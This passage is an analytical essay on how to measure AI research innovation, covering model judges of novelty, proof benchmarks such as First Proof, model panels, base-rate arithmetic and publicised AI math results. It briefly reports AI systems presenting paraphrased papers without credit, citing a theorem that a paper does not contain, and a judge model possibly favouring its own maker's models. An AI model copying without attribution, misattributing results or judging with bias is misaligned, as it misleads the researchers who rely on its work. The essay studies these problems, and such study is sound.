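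Sternlicht and colleagues assumed, however, that an older model's quick suggestion would be less novel than a highly rated paper, and they labeled the AI ideas accordingly. To check this, they asked a computer science professor to compare, without knowing the sources, 30 pairs of ideas, including 25 that the best judge had got wrong. The professor preferred the human idea in all 30 pairs, which supports the assumption, though it is one person's opinion.

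The wording of the question mattered even more than the choice of judge. GPT-5.4 failed on about 6% of the pairs with AI ideas when the prompt said that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was the novel one. It failed on 59% when the prompt asked which idea was novel without mentioning reviewers. Its verdict changed between the two prompts on more than half of the pairs. Two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right, so this instability is a problem even if some of the labels are wrong.

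A benchmark designer would mostly want to compare AI systems with each other. Sternlicht and colleagues compared ideas from Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet, acting as the judge, picked the Opus idea in 38% of pairs with one prompt and 67% with another.

Letting the judge look up earlier work didn't help much either. In one case, a judge correctly recognised a combination of two concepts as novel, but after reading papers that presented each concept separately, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination of existing ingredients. In another, the judge first recognised an AI idea as a collection of known parts, then reversed its verdict because none of the papers it had retrieved contained the whole collection. This is perhaps unsurprising, because most ideas have parts that somebody has published, and five abstracts can't show whether the combination was hard to think of. A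 newer model with unlimited web searches did no better than the best of the older judges and cost ten times as much.

### Highly rated ideas after a closer look

A judge who agrees perfectly with experts would also repeat their mistakes. Two experiments by overlapping teams show how large those mistakes can be. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than a hundred researchers in natural language processing. Some wrote research ideas, and others reviewed these alongside an AI system's ideas without knowing the source of each. On average, the reviewers rated the AI's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the experts' ideas 4.84, but they rated the AI's ideas slightly less feasible.

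The follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), tested the ideas by randomly assigning them to 43 researchers to carry out. Each researcher spent over a hundred hours on one idea and wrote a short paper about the results. Reviewers again didn't know whether a person or an AI had come up with each idea. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and expected effectiveness. The AI's earlier advantage disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

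The sample was small and the AI system is now old, so these results are weak evidence of how good current models' ideas are. They are more useful for understanding ratings of proposals. A rater has to imagine the experiment, and the proposal can leave out the details that would make the experiment fail.

In *All That Glitters Is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi asked thirteen experts to look for plagiarism in 50 AI-written research documents, rather than score their novelty. The experts found that 24% of the documents either paraphrased an existing paper, matching its method step by step, or borrowed heavily from one. The original researchers confirmed these cases. The documents didn't credit their sources, and automatic plagiarism detectors were poor at catching this copying because the wording was different.

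Reviewers who are asked for a novelty score may rely on memory, which makes a paraphrase of an obscure paper easy to miss. The experts in this study were told to suspect a source, so they looked for one. A model that retrieves existing ideas and rewords them could do well with reviewers who rely on memory and badly with those who search. It would be sensible to have reviewers search for sources before they give an opinion.

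### Referees for mathematical proofs

Proofs should be easier to judge than proposals because an expert can check each step, but checking them can still be difficult. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that some solutions from the first round of First Proof, which had no formal grading, were nearly impossible to vet.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the more careful second round. Mathematicians contributed ten problems that they had solved but not published, so the organisers had an answer to each problem and the AI systems couldn't look it up. The organisers also tested the candidate problems on several models and dropped two whose answers followed quickly from published results. They then ran four AI systems themselves: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three programs, built by academic teams, that direct one or more commercial models. One answer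 was missing because of a technical fault, so there were 39 submissions.

Thirty referees reviewed the submissions. The organisers then passed seventeen, rating five as essentially flawless and twelve as needing minor revisions. They rated three as needing major revisions and rejected the other nineteen.

The referees caught errors that would have fooled most readers. For a problem in geometry, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro easily deduced the answer from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author, but the paper contains no such theorem. For a problem about an equation with random noise, it cited a result as true everywhere when the result is true only almost everywhere, that is, except possibly on a set of measure zero. Those exceptions were the main difficulty of the problem. Another system, ProofCouncil, solved the same problem by a new route and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate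 result than the human solution had. All three referees rated its proof essentially flawless.

A passing grade didn't require a new idea, so passes can't simply be counted as innovations. The organisers told referees that a correct and comprehensible solution should get at least "minor revisions", however poor its citations. One problem was a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had settled in a 2025 paper. The three systems that passed on this problem all followed the outline of Schwartz's proof. One adapted parts of it line by line, including the labels of the points, without citing it. A referee, apparently Schwartz, called a similar omission in another submission "pretty shocking".

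The next round, First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), dealt with this better by scoring correctness, exposition and attribution separately. In October, First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil had solved nine of the ten new problems and GPT-6 Astra had solved seven, but that only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations.

Grading of this quality takes a lot of skilled work. Running the four systems in the second round cost about $9,100. Abouzaid and colleagues give no total for the refereeing, but the referees met at Harvard for two days. If all thirty worked on both days, they put in sixty days of expert work, or about a day and a half per submission. This much work can still leave doubt. The referees of one submission debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions, because its proof relied on a claim that they thought was probably true but would take substantial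 work to prove.

### Panels of model judges

Some benchmarks use several model judges instead, in the hope that one will catch what another misses. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected 82 unsolved problems from the mathematics and theoretical physics literature. Seven models attempted each problem, and four model judges independently assessed all 574 submissions. GPT-6 Astra did best. The four judges credited it with 15, 13, 9 and 9 solutions, an average of 14% of the problems, and all four agreed on eight solutions.

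GPT-5.6 Sol was more generous than the other judges to OpenAI's models and stricter with the rest. It accepted 22 solutions from the two OpenAI models, one of which was GPT-5.6 Sol itself, while the other three judges each accepted between 14 and 19. From the five models made by other companies, it accepted only 8 solutions, compared with 22 to 26 for the other judges. GPT-5.6 Sol might favour models from its own maker, or it might be better than the other judges at finding gaps in bad proofs. Nobody can tell which from these numbers, because no human expert checked the verdicts.

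The judges also recorded whether a submission claimed more than it had established. Of the 82 submissions from Qwen3.8-Max, Kimi K3 flagged 16 for this and GLM-5.3 flagged 61.

Li and colleagues point out that agreement between judges doesn't measure how often they are wrong, since they may share errors. In one submission, for example, Kimi K3 wrote a program to compute a quantity and a second program to check it by brute force. The programs agreed only because both used the same incorrect convention. An independent mathematical identity exposed the mistake.

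### How many accepted ideas are good

Because good research ideas are rare, a judge that is usually right can still accept more bad ideas than good ones. Suppose that 5% of an AI system's ideas are good, and that a judge accepts 80% of the good ideas and rejects 80% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, the judge accepts 40 of the 50 good ones and 190 of the 950 bad ones, so only 40 of the 230 accepted ideas, or about 17%, are good.

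A benchmark could accept an idea only if several such judges accept it. How much this helps depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. The table shows the share of accepted ideas that are good in the two extreme cases.

| Judges who must all accept | Unrelated mistakes | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 46% | 17% |
| 4 | 93% | 17% |

Four judges with identical mistakes would always agree and be no better than one. Real panels fall somewhere between identical and unrelated mistakes. I expect models that learned from much the same text to share more mistakes than referees with different training, but the studies above don't measure this. Requiring all four judges to approve an idea would also exclude many good ones. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would reject about 30 of the 50 good ideas.

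Even the single judge is useful for deciding what to test first, because it accepts only 230 of the 1,000 ideas, including most of the good ones.

The judge is much less useful for scoring. It accepts 23% of this system's ideas, but it would accept 20% from a null generator that produces no good ideas and 26% from a system with twice as many good ideas. If the first system also wrote more fluently, so that the judge accepted 25% of its bad ideas instead of 20%, its score would rise to 28%, above the better system's 26%. Changes in wording shifted the verdicts of Sternlicht and colleagues' judges by far more than this, so a lead of a few points in a judge's acceptance rate is very weak evidence that one system is more innovative than another.

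## Why an unconstrained open problem gives weak evidence

The judges in these studies at least knew what kind of thing they were reading, such as a research proposal or a proof. With an unconstrained open problem, they wouldn't know even that. This is an unsolved question posed with no set starting point, no required form of answer and no agreed check, for example "What is dark matter?" or "Find a new way to think about prime numbers". Such questions may look like the natural test of innovation, since nobody has an answer for the model to copy. The argument that they are a poor test has five premises:

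1. A result is strong evidence of insight only if an insightful system is much more likely to produce it than a null generator is.
2. When a question has no required form of answer, both kinds of system produce plausible text.
3. A failure is weak evidence against insight, because the problem may be unsolvable or merely too hard.
4. The successes that people announce usually lack a denominator, which is the number of problems and attempts behind them.
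5. Even a correct answer may have come from the literature or from a person who guided the system.

If all five premises are true, neither a success nor a failure on such a question should change anyone's mind much. The first premise follows from probability theory, but the other four are claims about what happens in practice and have exceptions.

### How far a result should move an opinion

The usual measure of the strength of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. To use it, one converts a probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), and multiplies:

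odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% probability that a system is insightful and an 80% probability that it is no better than a null generator. The odds that it is insightful are 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The system answers an open question, and a judge calls the answer promising. If the judge calls 60% of answers from insightful systems promising, and 40% of answers from null generators, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. The odds rise to 0.375, a probability of about 27%.

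The table compares this with three other results. All the probabilities are invented.

| Result | Probability if insightful | Probability if null generator | Likelihood ratio | Probability of insight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer judged "promising" | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Success that passes a reliable check | 5% | 0.01% | 500 | 99% |
| Failure | 95% | 99.99% | 0.95 | 19% |
| One success picked from 4,000 undisclosed attempts | almost 100% | 33% | 3 | 43% |

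The insightful system in this example solves only one problem in twenty, but a checked success is still nearly conclusive because a null generator would almost never produce one. A null success rate of 0.01% might suit a problem whose answer is a short list of numbers that a random search could conceivably hit, but it would be far too high for a long proof.

### Plausible text

In February 2026, the First Proof project held a pilot round with ten lemmas, which are intermediate results used to prove a larger theorem. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that the lemmas came from unreleased papers by team members. According to The Sociable, a technology news site, publicly available models confidently gave proofs for all ten, and two held up under expert review. If a model presents a confident proof whether or not it has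 found a correct one, a confident proof has a likelihood ratio of 1 and provides no evidence of success until someone checks it.

The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) gives a reason to expect this in *Mathematics in the age of AI*. Generative AI optimizes for output that looks satisfactory rather than for the property the output is supposed to indicate. People can do much the same without a computer. Tao mentions that every mathematician with a public email address regularly receives supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, and AI has greatly increased their number. Websites that collect open problems already hold dozens of AI-generated proofs. Tao thinks many of these are probably correct, but no expert has volunteered to vouch for a substantial number of them, and some submitters admit that they aren't qualified to do so themselves.

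The amount of text doesn't indicate innovation either. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) that submissions to the preprint server arXiv have doubled in some areas in less than a year. It thinks that discovery in mathematics has probably accelerated, but finds this hard to benchmark.

All these examples involve proofs, whose form makes errors much easier to find. A proof has to reach a particular statement, and a wrong proof has a step that fails. In November 2026, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). An essay on the nature of dark matter may contain no step that a reader could identify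 as the error. It can be vague wherever a definite claim would be risky, and its author can answer an objection by rewording a sentence.

Asking many questions can make up for a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 per question if the judge's rates of 60% and 40% are reliable. A system with 60 promising answers out of 100 would then have a combined likelihood ratio of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, which is stronger evidence than the checked success. But if a null generator could also reach 60% by writing more fluently, the hundred verdicts would provide no evidence of innovation.

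### Failures

Mathematicians have failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, but nobody concludes that they lack insight, because the problem is very hard. A system's failure on an open problem of unknown difficulty is likewise only weak evidence that it lacks insight. In the example above, a failure lowers the probability of insight by only one percentage point.

Some problems also have no solution of the kind the examiner wants, for example because they ask for an object that doesn't exist. Adamczewski and Bloom report Epoch AI's estimate that 10–40% of the problems in *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, most of which ask for an object with certain properties, are unsolvable. They also point out that a conjecture could be independent of Lean's axioms, in which case nobody could prove or disprove it in Lean.

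Repeated failures are strong evidence that a system lacks insight only if some of the problems are within reach. Suppose an insightful system has an independent 5% chance of solving each of fifty problems. If a system fails on all fifty, the probability that it is insightful falls from 20% to 2%. But if there is an even chance that the whole set is beyond any current system, fifty failures lower the probability only to 12%, and hundreds more would lower it only to about 11%. First Proof avoids this difficulty by using problems that its contributors have already solved.

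A model will always give some answer to a question such as "What is dark matter?" The question comes with no check that the answer could fail, so it isn't clear what a failure would be.

### Missing denominators

Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems* repeats a typical story from January 2026. Neel Somani, a software engineer, pasted a problem into ChatGPT and came back 15 minutes later to a full solution, which Somani formalized and found to be correct. Somani wanted a baseline for when models can solve open problems and when they struggle. That baseline must also include failures, but a failed attempt would probably not have made the news.

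A denominator can go missing without anyone hiding it. Imagine that 4,000 people each give one open problem to a null generator that has a 0.01% chance of solving it. The probability that at least one of them gets a solution is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^4000 ≈ 33%.

Only the person who gets lucky has a result to post. An insightful system with a 5% chance of solving each problem would almost certainly also produce a success, so the likelihood ratio is about 3, and the success raises the probability of insight to 43%. The same success in a single attempt, announced beforehand, would have raised it to 99%.

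If all 4,000 people had published their attempts, a single success would count against the system. An insightful system that solves 5% of such problems should have solved about 200, whereas a null generator would average 0.4, which is much closer to the single success.

The denominator of a success rate should also include repeated attempts at the same problem. A system with an independent 5% chance of success on each attempt has a 64% chance of solving a problem within twenty attempts, so "the model solved this problem" can describe very different levels of ability.

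Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* makes a similar distinction. It says the best AI results up to July 2026 show that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics, but that it is difficult to tell how common such results are among problems of significant interest. A fixed set of problems is meant to provide a rough denominator for estimating that rate.

Adamczewski and Bloom describe a published run in which Tsoukalas and colleagues gave a proof-searching agent all 353 statements of Erdős problems that a public library then contained in Lean. The agent resolved nine, or about 2.5%. Those nine came from seven problems, because some statements were parts or variants of a larger question, and only four of the seven were unambiguously settled. Someone who knew about the nine successes but not the number of attempts would probably have thought more highly of the agent.

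### Old papers and human help

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then an executive at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom's website listed the problems as open, but Bloom replied that this meant only that he personally didn't know of a paper with a solution. GPT-5 had retrieved existing papers with solutions, which was useful to mathematicians but didn't solve an open problem. Weil deleted the post.

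A later case was less clear. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro proved the statement in problem 281 on the same website. A reader then noticed that the result followed from two much older theorems, one of which Erdős had published with Harold Davenport in 1936. The model's proof took a different route, so the model probably hadn't copied the answer. But the problem had stayed open because nobody had put the two theorems together, which makes solving it less impressive than if decades of attempts had failed.

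Adamczewski and Bloom describe contamination as a spectrum for this reason. At one end, the model reproduces a solution from its training data. Towards the other, it recombines known results and techniques in ways that can amount to legitimate research. They say that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until the website popularised them, and that the solutions modified well-known techniques in straightforward ways. Others, such as the unit distance conjecture, were famous and had many papers about them.

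Even a small chance that a solution already exists can weaken the evidence a lot. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a supposedly open problem has a findable published solution, and that both an insightful system and a retrieving null generator would find it. The probability of a checked success is then about 6% for the insightful system and 1% for the null generator. The success raises the probability of insight from 20% to 60%, compared with 99% in the earlier calculation. If the chance of a published solution is 10%, the success raises it only to 27%, which is no better than a "promising" rating from the judge. A thorough literature search afterwards can restore much of the lost evidence, though Abram warns that traces of a paper may also be scattered across Reddit posts, lecture slides and transcripts of talks.

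The mathematician Peter Sarnak has proposed a stricter remedy called the "AlphaZero Test", which *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes. A theorem prover has to decide the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without access to outside data or theory. (AlphaZero was a program that learned chess and Go from the rules alone, by playing against itself.) The examiner knows the answer because Pierre Deligne proved the conjecture in the 1970s, but the system can't look it up. A success would be remarkable, but a failure would be almost uninformative because Deligne relied on a large body of theory that the test withholds.

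Human guidance is harder to exclude, because it can be so slight. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, describes a good example in *The QMA Singularity* (2025). Aaronson needed to know how close the largest eigenvalue of a certain matrix, which depended on a parameter θ, came to 1. After a few rounds of discussion, GPT-5 suggested looking at the sum

1/(1 − λ₁(θ)) + 1/(1 − λ₂(θ)) + … + 1/(1 − λ_N(θ)),

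where the λs are the matrix's eigenvalues. The sum becomes enormous when any eigenvalue gets close to 1, and it is a ratio of two polynomials in θ whose degree one can control, which was what the proof needed. Aaronson would have called the idea clever if a student had suggested it, but allows that GPT-5 might have seen a similar construction in its training data. Aaronson was also there to judge each suggestion and ask for another. A model left alone with the problem would have had to do this for itself.

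The First Proof pilot had the same difficulty on a larger scale. OpenAI submitted answers to all ten problems, and five of its proofs appeared to be correct, according to Scientific American, compared with two from public models. But OpenAI's answers came from a week-long sprint in which mathematicians expert in the relevant fields worked alongside its internal models. The Sociable notes that the rules required all the mathematical ideas to come from the AI. Scientific American calls the companies' internal efforts in the pilot opaque. An outsider can't tell whether the three extra proofs came from a stronger model, more computing or the experts' help.

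### Tao's shortcomings

In an essay based on a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao rewrites the claim that AI can do research mathematics as a template: some AI tools, at some expense and with some level of human supervision, can accomplish some research tasks in some fields with some success rate. Each "some" is a blank, and people who disagree about AI's abilities may be filling in the blanks differently. Tao thinks most of the public evidence doesn't come from controlled conditions and leaves important blanks empty.

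Adamczewski and Bloom arrange Tao's complaints into four shortcomings and add a fifth:

1. Companies and users announce successes and not failures, so nobody knows the success rate.
2. They often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much computing they used.
3. They don't publish their prompts and conversations, so a mathematician may have steered the search.
4. It is often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.
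5. Nobody gives the same problems to different models, so it is unclear which models could have solved them, or when models first became able to.

This list omits the problem of plausible text because Tao and the others have mathematics in mind, where the form of a solution is fairly well settled. The shortcomings it covers can remain even when every announced proof is correct.

Adamczewski and Bloom argue that a benchmark run under controlled conditions deals with all of them except contamination, which they try to avoid by choosing open problems. The cases above suggest that the success of this step depends on how well someone knows the literature. It is safer for the famous problems in their benchmark than for obscure ones, because specialists have been reading and writing about the famous problems for decades.

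### The release of 6 October 2026

OpenAI's largest release of mathematical results is a useful case because the company disclosed more than you would expect from Tao's complaints. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that the release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, and that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to the company. OpenAI warned that some manuscripts might contain errors.

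Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) break the 372 results down further in *On mass-produced math*. The last two columns of this table follow from their percentages.

| | Share of the 372 results | Approximate number | Share of about 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| All results | 100% | 372 | 9% |
| Problem fully solved | 63% | 234 | 6% |
| Only special cases solved | 27% | 100 | 3% |
| Complete formal proof in Lean | 42% | 156 | 4% |

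The rows overlap, since a result with a Lean proof may also be a full solution. "AI solved 372 open problems" and "AI fully solved about 6% of the open problems it tried" could describe the same release. Counting manuscripts instead of results would give a rate of 18%.

Given this number of attempts, luck is no longer a serious explanation. A null generator with a 0.01% chance of success per problem would average 0.4 successes in 4,000 attempts, while OpenAI had about 156, counting only those with formal proofs. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for research at this level, and it does not affect the comparison.

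The success rate is harder to interpret because it depends on which problems made up the 4,000. Leech and colleagues point out that the new rate is lower than the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement, but this doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse. A company can raise or lower its rate by posing easier or harder problems, so two rates are comparable only if they come from the same problems.

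The amount of computing used per result is also only partly known. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took computing equivalent to roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. That figure leaves out the computing used on the other 3,600 or so problems. If each failure took as much computing as a success, the total per result would be about 32 hours, or about eleven times the stated average.

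*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. This rules out a long conversation like Aaronson's for those results, but a single prompt can still contain a valuable hint, such as which theorem to start from. OpenAI's announcement lists summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results among its disclosures and doesn't mention prompts, but Leech and colleagues found that the same ten results come with the prompts used. Outsiders can't check what the prompt contributed to the other 362.

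One of the best results proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI says this result didn't come from its standard procedure, according to Leech and colleagues, who suspect it took far more than three hours of computing. The figures for a typical result may therefore be a poor guide to the one that most impressed people.

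Experts have to judge how much each solution owes to earlier work, one result at a time. A Lean proof doesn't necessarily make this easier, because it may differ from the proof in the paper published with it. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that the Lean proof of an earlier OpenAI result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof. When the two differ, an expert who reads the paper to see whether its main idea is new may be assessing an argument that Lean never checked.

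The fifth shortcoming has barely been addressed. OpenAI used a single unreleased model, so we can't tell from its figures whether a competitor's model, or OpenAI's own previous one, would have solved the same problems.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a counterexample

The strongest objection to this argument is that some open problems are so hard that solving one rules out random divergence. The Riemann hypothesis was an open problem, and nobody gave Alpöge and Claude a clue to the solution. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files of the proof compiled, and that a second, independently written proof checker accepted the 1,484,729 declarations on which the main theorems depend. Their proof can't have been luck, because no random generator would produce one that passes these checks in the lifetime of the universe.

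The objection from missing denominators also doesn't work here as it did before. If a null generator has a negligible chance of proving the hypothesis, its chance is still negligible after 4,000 attempts, or after a billion. It is also hard to argue that Anthropic just reported whichever famous problem turned out to be easy. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who made that argument about earlier results but thinks it fails here, because the Riemann hypothesis was the challenge people most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI.

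This objection is right about luck, but the Riemann hypothesis isn't an unconstrained open problem. An answer must prove one exact statement or its negation, and there is an agreed way to check it. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, already contained the statement. Torres reports that, the day after the announcement, two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. These two constraints, the required form and the check, make the null generator's chance of success so small. If someone had instead asked Claude for "a new way to think about prime numbers", nobody would have known what to conclude from 17 million lines of code or an elegant essay.

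So the example supports using open problems that come with constraints. It also shows that a problem without a starting point can provide very strong evidence if its form and check are strict enough and some system can solve it. But before November 2026, every attempt at this problem would have counted as an uninformative failure, which is the trouble with relying on such problems.

Unlike a benchmark, the proof also doesn't give a success rate, even if people named the problem in advance, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how many other famous problems its models have attempted. A system that solved one of the two famous problems it tried would be very different from one that solved one of two hundred.

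It is also unclear how to divide the credit between Alpöge and Claude. Alpöge wrote in the announcement that he had discovered the proof "working with Claude" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says that he began with an easier setting, that he then steered the work towards one where two ideas might combine, and that Claude made a decisive suggestion near the end. The work took months of repeated guidance by an expert, according to a Quanta Magazine report that Torres cites, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from single prompts.

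Claude very probably contributed a lot, because generations of excellent mathematicians had failed without it. But the proof is evidence about Alpöge and Claude together, so it can't show how well Claude would have done with an average mathematician or alone, which a benchmark of AI models would have to measure.

The novelty of the ideas is the hardest to judge. Alpöge released no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites from the same report, said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. The argument could be a new idea that needs all of that theory, a very long combination of existing methods, or some of each. Rubinstein used three AI systems to write a guide to the proof for human readers. Its second version, dated two days after the announcement, had 265 pages and reduced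 the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements, none of which it proved outright.

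## Difficulty that spans several fields

It can be hard to tell whether a solution contains a new idea or is a long combination of known methods. A benchmark designer can make this easier by choosing tasks that the standard methods of any single field can't solve. People often call such tasks cross-domain, but they also use the term for a benchmark that has tasks from many fields. GPQA, for example, covers biology, physics and chemistry, but a chemist can answer most of its chemistry questions without knowing any biology.

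A benchmark can cover many fields without having any single task that needs ideas from several of them, and vice versa. Covering many fields guards against mistaking a narrow skill for general ability. If a task needs ideas from several fields, a system is less likely to succeed by adjusting one field's usual method until the score improves. Such adjustments can be useful, but an ordinary optimization program can often make them without any insight.

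### Many fields in one benchmark

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents SDE, a set of 1,125 questions from biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. Experts divided real research projects into 43 "scenarios", which are recurring jobs such as predicting the product of a reaction. The best score in each field ranged only from 0.60 to 0.75, but scores for single scenarios varied far more. Within chemistry, GPT-5 scored 0.85 at retrosynthesis (planning how to make a molecule from simpler ones) and 0.23 at working out a molecule's structure from its nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum. Chance can't explain this gap, because the scores come from 48 and 31 questions and have standard errors of about 0.05 and 0.08.

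A benchmark can cover many fields without testing many skills. Ten tasks from ten sciences might all require little more than fitting a curve to data.

Song and colleagues also gave the models eight whole projects, in which a model proposes something, a program tests it, and the model tries again. The models scored high on retrosynthesis questions, but when planning complete routes they often wrote down impossible molecules and did no better than older specialized programs. They were poor at questions about transition metal complexes, yet three of them found the most polarizable complex out of 1.37 million within 100 suggestions. A hundred random picks would have had a 0.007% chance of including it, though a fair null generator would also use the test results after each round.

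These results are for models from 2025. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models, many of them much newer, on 1,116 questions about experimental evidence such as spectra and microscope images. The best, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%. Average scores for chemistry, biology and materials science were within four percentage points of one another, but those for subfields ranged from 27.8% for organic and polymer materials to 41.6% for organic chemistry. The questions differ from SDE's, so the scores aren't comparable, but the averages for whole fields again hide much of the variation within them.

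Creative ability may be just as uneven. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models the eight tasks in *CreativityPrism*, which cover divergent thinking, creative writing and logical reasoning, and concluded that strength in one domain rarely carries over to the others. Measures of novelty agreed especially poorly. For example, the correlation was −0.25 between a measure of how abruptly the meaning shifts between sentences of a story and a measure of whether a computer program differs from existing solutions.

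In the same study, average scores for writing and logical reasoning correlate at about 0.62 across all 17 models, because the largest models tend to be better at both. Among the ten smaller models the correlation is about −0.43, though ten models are too few to distinguish this from zero. General ability seems to carry over between tasks, but any creativity beyond it may not. None of the eight tasks involves natural science, so extending this finding to research would be a guess. Still, it is a good reason not to infer a model's scientific creativity from its short stories.

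### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

The classic example of a discovery that needed two fields dates from 1986, when the information scientist Don Swanson proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome. People with the syndrome have attacks, usually in the cold, in which the blood vessels in their fingers and toes narrow until the skin turns white and numb.

Swanson did no experiments and worked entirely from published papers. Some of these showed that fish oil makes blood less viscous, makes platelets less likely to clump, and makes blood vessels less prone to constrict. Others reported that people with Raynaud's tend to have the opposite problems. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other, so nobody had put the findings together:

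fish oil → thinner blood, less clumping, less constriction → fewer attacks

The idea that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome was new. It was also far-fetched, in that specialists in either subject had little reason to read about the other. It was easy to test by giving patients capsules of fish oil or a placebo and exposing them to cold air. In 1989, a small controlled trial found that fish oil delayed attacks in people with the primary form of the syndrome, but not in people whose Raynaud's came from another disease.

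Pairing a random substance with a random disease could produce an idea just as new and even more far-fetched, but there would be no reason to expect it to work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one such pair in a thousand works, and that the literature contains a chain like Swanson's for half of the pairs that work and 2% of those that don't. Then about 2.4% of the pairs with a chain would work, which is 24 times the rate for random pairs. Most pairs with a chain would still fail, so a chain is a good reason to run a trial but can't replace it.

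A program can also look for such chains mechanically, by listing the terms that two separate groups of papers share. This program would be a rather good recombining null generator, and an AI system would have to beat it to show insight on tasks of this kind. Swanson's own example no longer works as a test, since it is probably in the training data of every large language model.

*Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (Liu, Dubova and colleagues, 2026) studied random pairing directly, but with consumer products instead of science. People and seven language models invented features for products such as cars and backpacks. In one condition they had to borrow from a random source, such as a cactus, and in the other they started from an unmet need. About a thousand people then rated the ideas.

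More distant pairings produced more original ideas. But originality correlated negatively with feasibility (−0.74) and hardly at all with usefulness (−0.08). One participant, given a pickle as inspiration, proposed a green desk that smells of vinegar and releases juice when squeezed. The idea scored 4.78 out of 5 for originality and 1.22 for utility. The random sources made people's ideas more original but, on average, made no difference to the models'. People's ideas tended to be more useful when they borrowed how the source works rather than how it looks.

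Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Pollination Retrieval*, offer a definition that separates a useful connection from mere distance. An idea from an earlier paper is transferable to a research problem if it meets three conditions:

1. The earlier paper has no topic in common with the problem.
2. The two are analogous. At least two objects in the problem correspond to objects in the paper, and at least one relation between the objects holds on both sides.
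3. The paper's contribution, carried across by the analogy, helps to solve the problem.

One example is the diffusion model, a technique behind many image generators, which learns by gradually turning complicated data into something simple. A 1997 paper in statistical physics describes how to drive a system from one equilibrium state to another. The complicated data correspond to the first state and the simple result to the second, and in both cases the first is converted into the second.

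The team's test for analogy rejected about 91% of citations between papers with no shared topic, mostly because the cited paper served only as background. This suggests that most links between distant topics don't transfer ideas, even when a researcher chose them. The test's definition of analogy is a little narrow, however. Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome would fail its second condition, because fish oil acts on the syndrome rather than corresponding to anything in it.

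### Whether models make such connections

In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can solve research problems without looking anything up. They had a model rewrite the abstracts of 1,214 ICLR 2025 papers as problems that didn't reveal the solutions, then asked three open models to propose solutions and revise them after criticism. A model judge decided whether each proposal was feasible and would solve the problem. The best model succeeded on over 70% of the problems, but matched the published solution at most about 19% of the time.

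Mishra and colleagues take the difference as a sign of real problem-solving instead of recall. It may be, but nobody built any of the proposals, and AI ideas have lost their advantage before when researchers carried them out. The success rate also depends on the judge. With a second judge, the best model's rate rose from 74% to 84%. In a separate study on newer papers, twenty experts compared proposals with published solutions, and their agreement had a kappa of only 0.24, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

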